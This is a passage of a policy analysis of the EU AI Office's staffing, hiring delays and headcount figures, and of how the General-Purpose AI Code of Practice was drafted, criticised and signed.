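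National balance is not a formal requirement. The European Commission encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries for the team leader's job, but said it would recruit on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality. Baneth thought an "implicit political desire" for a diverse staff was more likely than a fixed distribution. According to Transformer, the pressure for balance has slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates. That may have happened in individual cases, but a large effect is hard to believe. The under-represented countries make up more than half of the member states and include Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland, so a preference for their citizens would still leave a wide choice.

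The imbalance seems to come mostly from the labour market. Agence Europe, reporting the auditors' findings, said that Germans, Dutch and Austrians were the most under-represented nationalities in the EU civil service relative to the reference rate. The problem remained two years later, when Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026) described German, Dutch, Finnish and other Nordic graduates as largely staying away from EU competitions, and pointed to stronger labour markets at home. The auditors also found that IT and digital policy specialists were hard to attract. German AI engineers belong to both groups, so the Office would have had trouble recruiting them even without competition from AI companies.

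The Commission chose Brussels for administrative reasons. The staff rules require people to live near their place of work, but the Commission decides where that is. In 2024 the Office offered Brussels or Luxembourg, with up to three days a week of remote work, while the 2026 call lists only Brussels. Neither city is a major centre of AI research. Pal listed London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam and Barcelona as the places where European experts prefer to work. The Commission could legally place a small technical team in Paris or Amsterdam, but this would separate the engineers from the lawyers who work on the same cases.

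The contracts are short partly because of the rules and partly because of Commission practice. Article 88 of the CEOS limits this type of contract agent to six years in one institution. It does not require a first contract of only one year, so the Commission could offer three years from the start. New staff currently spend their first nine months on probation, which leaves only three months before their first contract ends. The engineer in Lisbon would have to give up a job and move to another country on those terms. Even if the Commission renews every contract, a specialist who started in autumn 2024 has to leave by autumn 2030 or find another type of post.

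An independent agency would have had an advantage in hiring contract agents. According to the European Commission, agencies can in some cases offer them indefinite contracts. The AI Office, as a directorate in a Commission department, offers them only fixed terms. Recital 29 of the Omnibus calls for "permanent personnel", but every job in the July 2026 call is temporary.

The Commission could do more about slow hiring than about any other obstacle. The two separate registrations and the open-ended wait in a database are administrative choices, although some delay is unavoidable because the Office can't fill unfunded jobs and candidates have to pass the CAST test at some point. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. People with rare skills are the most likely to do this because they have the most offers, so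 slow hiring especially hurts recruitment where the Office's pay is already least competitive.

### The researchers who came anyway

The Office has still attracted some strong people. According to Transformer, the AI Safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The Office also hired Simon Möller, previously at Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had worked at the British AI Security Institute. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, later became lead scientific adviser.

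Their careers suggest that some researchers care less about pay than the comparison with AI companies implies. For someone at a university or think tank, the Office's salary is decent, and few other jobs offer a chance to use legal powers to inspect the most advanced models. The Office can also recruit from industry and the British institute, although both pay better.

A few good appointments don't show that the Office can fill a whole team, though. The first researchers to join a new regulator are likely to be the ones who care most about its mission, and the next 40 may be harder to persuade. The Office must also keep the people it hires, and at least two moved to the UK institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. The institute appeals to much the same people, so the Office can lose staff to it even when they don't care about a Silicon Valley salary.

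### The October 2026 reflection group

The Commission is reviewing its whole organisation, and an outside group has advised it on the civil service. Catherine Day, a former secretary-general of the Commission, chaired the nine-member group, which published its report on 26 October 2026. The group's nine recommendations are not Commission policy, but the Commission describes them as a "key, external input" to its review, whose final version is due by the end of the year.

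The group proposed opening senior posts to outsiders, according to Europa Press' *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026). This could help the AI Office, since a wider field might have shortened its long search for a head of AI Safety or produced someone with a more technical background. But senior appointments affect only a few people, and contract agents do most of the evaluation work.

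The group also recommended that the Commission "optimise" its mix of permanent and temporary staff. Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission's civil service as a case of institutional adaptation* places this proposal in the tradition of the 2014 staff reform, which increased temporary hiring. Depending on how the Commission interprets it, the proposal could lead to better careers for contract agents or simply to more contract agents. The group worked within the existing Staff Regulations, so it was unlikely to propose a new salary table or an end to the six-year limit.

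The criticism Day's group makes of the Commission's culture may be more useful to the AI Office. The group found a habit of over-compliance, in which trying to avoid every risk creates long and complicated procedures. It was writing about administration in general, but the same caution could easily slow recruitment.

Another of the group's proposals could make it harder for the Office to hire. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reported that the group wants a Chief AI Officer for the Commission and an AI officer in every department, with their responsibilities settled by mid-2027. These officers would oversee the Commission's own use of AI, not AI providers. But in the year the AI Office hopes to fill its 40 jobs, the departments would also be looking for Europeans who understand AI and are willing to work for the Commission.

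## How many people did it hire, and how long did hiring take?

At the end of July 2026, days before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 145 staff. About half of them (72) worked in the two units that oversee GPAI models, with 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, attributes these figures to a Commission official. Only some of those 72 have the technical background to test a model.

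### Hiring rounds since 2024

The AI Office's first calls for applications, in March 2024, were for technology specialists and administrative assistants. RegImpact's *The AI Office is hiring* (2024) reposts the advertisement, which described the specialists' job as governing "the most cutting-edge AI models". Another round followed in July, and Transformer reported that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists from the two rounds.

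The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) announced calls for lawyers and for policy specialists in December, nine months after the first call for technical staff. Successful applicants could join any of the Office's then five units, so an unknown share of them went to work on something other than GPAI models. The announcement gave no number of posts. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Voss, a German MEP who had worked on the AI Act, complained that it was unclear how many posts the Commission would fill.

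For the next year and a half, the Office seems to have relied on earlier applicants and single vacancies. Besides the team leader it sought in spring 2025, the Regulation and Compliance unit advertised for someone to lead its communication and outreach (European Commission, *Team Leader*, 2025). In July 2026 the unit had an opening for one lawyer (European Commission, *Legal Officer*, 2026), separate from the Commission's much larger call for contract agents that month.

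| Call | Applications closed | Posts or people hired |
|---|---|---|
| Technology specialists, March and July 2024 | 27 March 2024 for the first round | 27 specialists from both rounds |
| Lead Scientific Adviser, November 2024 | 13 December 2024 | Alessandro Abate, announced on 30 July 2026 |
| Legal and policy officers, December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | No number announced |
| Team leader for high-risk requirements, May 2025 | 2 June 2025 | One post |
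| Team leader for communication and outreach, December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | One post |
| Contract agents for enforcement, July 2026 | 8 September 2026 | About 40 posts during 2027, if the budget allows |

The job descriptions changed as the Office moved from writing rules to enforcing them. In December 2024 it wanted legal officers who could draft guidelines, secondary legislation and codes of practice. Applicants needed three years' experience in EU digital legislation, and a background in technical standards was an advantage. The European Commission's July 2026 call instead required hands-on experience of compliance monitoring, audits or investigations. The new lawyers will join case teams with technology specialists. Paralegals will manage the evidence, and operations specialists will track what each provider has sent and which deadlines it has missed.

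A regulator needs this kind of support from its first case, but the Commission advertised for it only weeks before the enforcement powers began, and none of the recruits will start before 2027. Until then, the Office has to run its first investigations largely with people it hired while it was preparing the rules. Some of them will no doubt be good investigators, and the lawyers who drafted guidelines know well what they mean, but these staff also have more guidelines to write.

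### Growth from about 60 people to 145

In May 2024 the Commission planned for an Office of 140 staff. It still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews, so about 60 already worked in the directorate that became the Office. The February plan for 100 people had also included 80 new recruits, so the total probably rose because the Commission counted more of its existing staff.

Voss put the total at around 85 in December 2024. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported that it was 100 by May 2025 and that the Commission aimed to reach 140 by the end of that year. *The European AI Office*, an article on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, likewise described a team of "more than 100 experts" one year after the launch.

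By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and more ambitious hiring plans. It told Transformer that it would recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In June 2026 it had just over 140 staff, and at the end of July it was still about 15 short of the planned total.

Hiring slowed as enforcement approached. The Office gained about 25 people in the four months or so between May and autumn 2025, when the legal and policy officers were due to arrive. In the ten months before August 2026, it gained only about 20. These figures are rounded, but the difference is too large for rounding to explain. The two large calls were more than a year and a half apart, which may explain much of the slowdown, because a call adds to the headcount only months later.

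More than two-thirds of the staff added since late 2024 seem to have gone to implementing the AI Act. Of the 85 staff in Voss's count, only around 30 worked specifically on the Act. By July 2026 the two units responsible for it had 72 people, about 42 more, while the rest of the Office had grown from about 55 to 73. The comparison is rough because Voss counted people by task and the Commission official counted them by unit.

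Voss wrote that in December 2023 the Commission had offered 80 additional staff "for the AI Act's implementation", and he objected that the Office was counting people who worked on international coordination or AI for societal good. The Office has grown by about 85 people since May 2024, so the Commission has kept its promise if all of them count. If only staff implementing the Act count, as Voss argued, it had not kept the promise by the time enforcement began, because the two main units had 72 people altogether, some of whom had worked on the Act before the Office existed.

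### Why the published figures disagree

In the last week of July 2026, news reports gave at least five different numbers for the staff who would enforce the new rules. Most of these numbers are consistent once each is matched to a unit.

The figure of 71 comes from *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, a report by the Cypriot outlet Politis based on a Commission briefing. It counts staff in AI Safety and in Regulation and Compliance, and is one lower than the sum of the two figures Soares obtained at about the same time, a difference that a single arrival or departure would explain.

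Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 as the size of AI Safety, the unit that evaluates models. That is two fewer than the official's figure from two days later. The headline is misleading about enforcement as a whole because it leaves out the lawyers in Regulation and Compliance.

The same problem affects the estimate from Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who told Soares that "only about 35 people" work on enforcement. That is close to the size of either unit alone and about half their combined size. Touzet may have left out people in Regulation and Compliance who deal with other parts of the Act, which would be reasonable, but 35 is probably too low as a count of everyone who might work on a case against a provider.

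The number 38 has caused the most confusion because it is both the number of people already in AI Safety and the number of extra posts the Commission has proposed for the Office in the 2027 budget. The Associated Press story *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion by "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies", which wrongly suggests that 38 newcomers were about to start work. The Office had more than 140 staff in June and 145 at the end of July, so it can have grown by only a few people between those dates.

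In her parliamentary answer in June, Virkkunen put AI Safety at over 40 people, but the official's figure at the end of July was 38. Perhaps a few people left, or her answer may have included trainees or national experts on loan whom the later count left out. The newest available figure, from a New York Times article of 27 September cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), is about 40, which does not resolve the difference. On any of these counts, AI Safety barely changed in size between June and September 2026, the months in which its work became enforceable.

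| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned total, about 80 of them still to recruit | Euronews |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Total staff | Voss |
| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff working specifically on the AI Act | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | Total staff | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Total staff | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Total staff | Agence Europe |
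| June 2026 | More than 40 | AI Safety | Agence Europe |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | Total staff | Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 38 | AI Safety | Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | 34 | Regulation and Compliance | Soares |
| 30 July 2026 | About 35 | People working on enforcement, as estimated by SaferAI | Soares |
| End of July 2026 | 71 | AI Safety plus Regulation and Compliance | Politis |
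| 27 September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety | Uuk |

In May 2026, the European Commission's web page still gave the staff total as "more than 125", the figure from the previous autumn, so it does not show recent growth.

### How many work on models, and how many can test one

Between 38 and 72 people worked on GPAI models at the end of July 2026. The lower figure counts only AI Safety staff. The higher one adds everyone in Regulation and Compliance, which is certainly too many, because that unit also works on the rest of the Act. Its other tasks include preparing implementing legislation and setting up advisory bodies, according to a European Commission vacancy notice (2025). If half of its staff worked on models, the total would be 55, or 38% of the Office.

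The technical staff are an even smaller group, and the Commission has not given an exact number. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said in an answer in June that most of the people in AI Safety had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The unit has just over 40 people, so at least 21 have technical backgrounds. Even if everyone in the unit did, they would make up little more than a quarter of the Office. Regulation and Compliance may have a few more technical staff.

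The 27 technology specialists from the 2024 rounds fall within that range, but that figure counts people recruited, and some of them may since have left or joined other units. The July 2026 call also extends the job title to project managers and to social scientists who run surveys. These people are useful to an AI regulator, but not all of them can build a test of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

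For the same reason, the 2027 intake may not add 40 people who can evaluate models. The Commission has not divided the posts among its four profiles, only one of which is technical. If all 40 recruits arrive and nobody leaves, the two main units will grow from 72 people to about 112. They would have to add just over three people a month, roughly the rate at which the whole Office, with its six units, has grown since May 2024.

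### Lead times and the two senior vacancies

The Commission had expected its first technology specialists to start in autumn 2024, but in mid-December it was still recruiting from that round. Some specialists may have been working in Brussels by then, so individual delays could have been shorter. The schedule for legal and policy officers was tighter, with interviews in early 2025 and the first starts in spring, two or three months after the deadline.

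The senior posts took far longer.

| Recruitment | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First technology specialists | Deadline, 27 March 2024 | Recruitment still under way, 12 December 2024 | More than 8 months |
| Head of AI Safety | Unit created, 16 June 2024 | Appointment reported, 19 December 2025 | 18 months |
| Lead Scientific Adviser | Post created, 16 June 2024 | Appointment announced, 30 July 2026 | More than 25 months |
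| Lead Scientific Adviser | Deadline, 13 December 2024 | Appointment announced, 30 July 2026 | More than 19 months |
| Contract agents for enforcement | Deadline, 8 September 2026 | Starts expected during 2027 | About 4 to 16 months |

The long vacancy in the Office's two senior technical posts seems to have been unplanned. When the Office opened in June 2024, Agence Europe reported that both appointments were expected that summer. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, noted that both posts were still empty after more than 100 days. The think tank contrasted this with the American AI Safety Institute, which had hired the well-known researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety in a similar time, and with the British institute, which had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies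 in less than three months. That total is less impressive than it sounds, since a dozen researchers with four or five years each would reach it.

The think tank wanted a scientist rather than an insider to head AI Safety. The Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, a policy official. That choice is defensible, because the head of a unit that brings formal cases against large companies has to get decisions through the Commission, and an outside researcher would have needed time to learn how. The 18 months it took to find a policy official are harder to explain. The unit had no head when the GPAI obligations began in August 2025, and Delescluse had less than eight months after his appointment to prepare it for enforcement.

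His appointment also made it more important to fill the other vacancy, for a Lead Scientific Adviser, because a unit led by a policy official depends more on a senior scientist's advice. That search was slow even to start. The Commission created the post in June 2024, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) did not report it open until November. Applicants then had less than four weeks to apply. They needed EU citizenship and at least 15 years of professional experience. The basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, at least twice what an experienced contract agent could expect.

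The post attracted candidates at that level of pay. In May 2025, five months after the deadline, a senior official told Kroet that the Commission had received "dozens of applications". The process was still going on, so most of the delay came after people had applied. The Commission may have found none of them suitable, or taken a very long time to choose.

The Commission may have been cautious about candidates' nationality. Kroet recalled Fiona Scott Morton, an American whom the Commission picked in 2023 as chief economist, a role in which she would have had a say in penalties for large technology companies. EU rules allowed the appointment, but she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. After that, the Commission was unlikely to look outside the EU for somebody to help judge American AI models.

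The press release on enforcement included the news of Abate's appointment as scientific adviser. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates that release to 30 July 2026, three days before the Office gained its enforcement powers. The Commission could have chosen him earlier, but Bertuzzi reported on 19 December 2025 that the Office still had no scientific adviser. Even if the Commission chose Abate the next day, it did so more than a year after applications closed.

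### Who came and who left

Besides its early recruits from Oxford, Google and the British AI Security Institute, the Office has technical staff seconded from national governments. Luca Massarelli, a technology specialist on secondment, has a background in academic research and national cyber defence, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. He works mainly on the cybersecurity of GPAI models, a field that Virkkunen singled out as a strength of the unit.

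Abate also came from academia. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 and worked at Stanford, the research institute SRI International and TU Delft, according to the European Commission. His field is proving mathematically that automated systems will behave as intended, which is closely related to AI safety but less so to the daily work of training and testing large language models.

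Of the five technical recruits whose previous employers are public, only Simon Möller came directly from a company that develops leading models. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because well-known researchers attract more attention than engineers do. Still, experience inside such a company would be especially valuable to a regulator that has to specify which internal records and systems it wants to see. The British and American institutes sought recruits with that experience from the start.

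Departures are harder to count than hires because the headcounts show only the net change. Two people are known to have moved to the British institute in 2025, and others may have left. Losing two people is not unusual for an office of more than 125, but if both were among the 27 technology specialists, the Office lost 7% of that group to a single competitor within a year.

The most senior known departure was that of Kilian Gross, who moved to another job within the Commission. The Commission had put him in charge of Regulation and Compliance in 2024, and he had become deputy director of the Office by November 2025. That month the Commission named him director for enabling and emerging technologies, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). Gross had more than 25 years at the Commission and had played a key role in the AI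 Act. His new job is in the same department, so his former colleagues can still ask him for advice. But at the end of November 2025, almost four months after the GPAI obligations began, the Office was about to lose its deputy director and had no head of AI Safety or scientific adviser.

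## How did a small Office get the Code of Practice written?

The AI Office appointed 13 outside experts to draft the Code of Practice, while its own staff and a consortium of consultants it hired ran the consultation. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the legal deadline and 23 days before the GPAI obligations began.

The Office could hardly have written the Code alone. When the second draft came out in December 2024, only around 30 of the Office's staff, by Voss's count, worked specifically on the AI Act, and both senior technical posts were vacant.

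### Why the Act relies on a code

The Act leaves many details of Articles 53 and 55 open, such as which evaluation methods count as state of the art and how much testing is enough. In most EU product law, harmonised standards supply such details. Standards bodies usually take years to write them, but the GPAI duties were due to apply only 12 months after the Act entered into force. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as a way to make compliance easier while outside bodies develop the standards.

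Article 56 tasks the Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, so the Office did not have to write the text itself. The code was due by 2 May 2025, which would have given providers three months to prepare. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could adopt common rules, but its own staff would then have had to draft them.

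### Thirteen drafters and about a thousand participants

The Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 took part in an online opening session on 30 September, including model providers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, civil-society groups and academics. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, put the number of approved organisations at nearly 400, so the 1,000 were presumably individuals.

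Participants joined four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. The 13 experts led these groups as chairs and vice-chairs and drafted the text. The Office chose them from volunteers, seeking expertise, independence, and a balance of gender and geography. They did not have to accept the Commission's pay scale or move to Brussels, so the Office could call on people it had little chance of hiring. One was Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer based in Montreal, who was among the chairs who helped draft the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

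Each draft went through much the same cycle, in which the chairs published a text, the working groups discussed it online, participants commented in writing and the chairs revised it. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The chairs had three weeks between the comment deadline and the next draft, which works out at about 17 submissions a day.

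Providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first was on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft, and others followed in each round. The European Commission justified the extra meetings by calling providers the "main addressees" of the Code.

Consultants took over part of the administration. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Office had given the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. People who dealt with the consortium told Corporate Europe Observatory that it managed contacts with participants, handled external communications, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The last task is the most sensitive, because a chair with 354 submissions to read may well rely on the summaries.

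Office staff selected the experts and participants, hosted the meetings, published the drafts and kept the member states informed through the AI Board. In the same months they were preparing guidelines and a template for the public summaries of training data. In a statement accompanying the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the safety and security chapter called the Office's staff exceptional but "not many", and wrote that constant urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

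The Office used outside drafters to produce a technical text it did not yet have the people to write. But the experts who best understood the reasons for each measure did not work for the Office, whose staff would have to apply the text to companies.

### Why the Code was late

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The Office invites participants |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop with providers |
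| November 2024 | First draft, with comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | GPAI obligations begin |

The Act allowed nine months from its entry into force on 1 August 2024. The Office spent the two months before the opening plenary running a public consultation and choosing the experts, which left the drafters seven months for work that took them just over nine. Even if they had started on 1 August and worked at the same speed, they would have finished on 11 May 2025, nine days after the deadline.

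In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that the short gap after the first round of comments had limited them mainly to clarifications and added detail. In the third draft, they wrote that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation, "both externally and internally". That draft was nearly a month late, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but the Commission still promised the final Code for May in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

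Most of the remaining delay came after the third draft. Comments on it closed on 30 March, 33 days before the legal deadline, but the final text took another 102 days.

Staff shortages probably contributed to the late start, because the Office had only had its structure since June 2024 and was still recruiting its first specialists. The chairs' remarks about overworked staff also support this explanation. Staff shortages are a weaker explanation for the delay in spring 2025, when the Office was larger and the main task was to settle the wording, which was the chairs' job. The chairs did not blame the missed deadline on a lack of Office staff in any of their statements.

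Disagreement over the content is better documented. In a paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, the lobby group BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Kroet reported that publishers thought earlier drafts conflicted with copyright law, while technology companies found them too restrictive. A change that satisfied one side was likely to anger the other, and the drafters needed a text that the largest providers would sign.

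The evidence that lobbying changed the Code's text is stronger than the evidence that it delayed the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported at the end of April that the US government's mission to the EU had also sent a letter objecting to the Code, but the letter came too late to explain the slow third draft. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argued on 30 June that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage. Talks with those companies could have lengthened the final revision.

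The most likely explanation is that the process started late and the chairs then could not settle a dispute between publishers and AI companies in a month. More staff might have let the process start some weeks earlier, but would have done little to resolve the dispute.

### Three chapters

The transparency chapter applies to every signatory, whatever the size of its models. Its single commitment requires signatories to keep documentation up to date and share relevant information with companies that build on their models. A standard form lists what to record, which also lets the Office's staff compare providers field by field.

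The copyright chapter also applies to all signatories and contains one commitment, to adopt and follow a copyright policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the chapter's measures include crawling the web lawfully, respecting rights holders' opt-outs and handling complaints.

The safety and security chapter is by far the longest and applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs cut its commitments from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version. A signatory adopts a framework that explains how it manages systemic risk, then identifies and analyses the risks of each model. It decides whether those risks are acceptable under criteria it has set itself, and may not go ahead with the model if they are not. The other commitments cover safeguards, protection against theft, reports to the Office, internal responsibilities, serious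 incidents and record-keeping.

The chapter sets deadlines for reporting incidents. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days from learning of the model's involvement to send a first report. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

### What a Model Report demands of its reader

Under Commitment 7, a provider must send the Office a Safety and Security Model Report for a model with systemic risk. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

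| What the provider submits | What an Office employee has to judge |
|---|---|
| A description of the model, its training and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt | Whether the description fits the test results and the versions on sale |
| A detailed justification for accepting the risks, with safety margins and the conditions under which it would no longer hold | Whether the margins allow for everything the provider does not know |
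| Results and methods of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each | Whether the tests brought out the model's full abilities and the scoring was fair |
| Safety and security measures, including the limits of the safety measures | Whether a determined attacker could get around them |
| Available reports from external evaluators, or the reasons for not using any | Whether the evaluators were qualified and independent, or the reasons are good enough |
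| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | Whether the current safeguards will still be adequate |

Suppose a provider tests whether its model can break into simulated company networks. The model succeeds in 27 of 150 attempts, or 18%. Under the provider's framework, the risk is acceptable if the success rate is below 20%, so the provider releases the model and sends the Office its report with five sample attempts.

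In 15 of the 150 attempts, however, a faulty tool crashed before the model could do anything, and the provider counted these as failures. Without them, the model succeeded in 27 of 135 attempts, or exactly 20%, so the risk is no longer acceptable under the provider's own rule. A random sample of five has only a 41% chance of including at least one crashed attempt, while a sample of 50 would almost certainly include several. The Code lets the Office ask for more samples, but someone has to suspect a problem first.

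Someone who has run such tests would ask how often the tools failed. They would also question a safety margin of two percentage points, because the Code requires the margin to allow for tests that understate what a model can do. A lawyer without that experience could confirm that the report contains every required part and still miss both problems.

The employee will often be reading about a model already on sale. A provider must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market, and does not need the Office's approval first. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

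Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which adds to the reading. There are a few exceptions, for example if a more capable model is coming within a month. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If each had one leading model, that would mean roughly 10 to 30 reports or updates a year, before any exceptions.

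Some of the Code's terms still needed interpretation long after publication. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the Office held about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, dated 28 October 2026, analyses how to read Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for the measure that most needs clarification. The checklist will help Office staff who did not take part in the drafting, but it arrived almost three months after they had to start enforcing the rules.

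### Criticisms and replies

Rights holders objected to the pace and to the weakening of the copyright measures. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure", according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The second draft required companies to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets, while the third required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The new wording is less demanding, though the European Commission's announcement of the third draft described the change as keeping the core measures in a simpler and clearer form.

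Writers also wanted companies to list every title used for training. The reply to this demand is stronger, because the Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, and a voluntary code is a poor place to add a much larger duty. Rights holders may still be right that authors will not be able to tell from a summary whether a company used a particular book.

Civil-society groups complained mainly about access. They could not join the provider workshops, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the promised minutes never reached them. In working-group meetings, they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Their own workshop came only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing at that point that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process.

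Kroet reported that the Commission denied giving technology companies more access, but it had announced workshops for providers only. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He saw a possible compromise in which the Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct contact with the chairs. Separate meetings with companies make sense when the text covers their internal testing. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend, since the Office could have shared them with trade secrets removed.

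Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl filed a formal complaint about the consultants with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules, because Microsoft had named Wavestone a partner of the year and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but can be politically problematic. There is no public evidence that the consortium slanted a summary. A larger Office could have avoided the conflict-of-interest question by summarising the comments itself.

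Human-rights and children's groups also objected to the content. The third draft had made risks to fundamental rights an optional category, partly on the argument that they arise in finished products rather than in models. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) replied that the Act requires providers to assess all systemic risks, whatever duties others have further down the chain. The final Code partly addresses this objection by requiring signatories to consider broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which ones are systemic for their model. Signatories must also treat every risk on a separate fixed list as systemic. Providers therefore keep much of the discretion that the groups objected to.

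An MEP complained to the European Ombudsman about another possible gap, this time between the Act and the Code on energy use. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry that followed. When the Ombudsman closed the inquiry, she encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy use (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

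Industry made the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the plenary, but Google left out the separate workshops. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission answered that the Code is voluntary and that companies may show compliance in other ways. This answers the legal objection but only partly answers the practical one, because the Office compares other methods with the Code and supervises non-signatories more closely.

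Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defended the code as a possible model for governing advanced AI worldwide. Benifei and McNamara, who co-chaired the European Parliament's working group on the Act, called it timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. "Timely" overstates it, since the text left companies only 23 days to prepare.

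### Who signed

The latest copy of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Aleph Alpha from Germany and Cohere from Canada. The other twelve are WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Almawave and AI Studio Delta.

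The list has shrunk from 28 names to 21. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 names on 1 August 2025, and an earlier copy of the European Commission's page shows 28. Eight of those 28 no longer appear, and one new name has been added. The Commission gives no reason on the page. None of the eight, which include Lawise and Cyber Institute, is a well-known model developer, so their departure makes little difference to the supervision of systemic risk.

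Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes xAI's statement, in which the company supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused altogether. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025 and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A year later Meta signed a different code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content (PPC Land, *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, 2026), but it still had not signed this one. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

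### What signing changes

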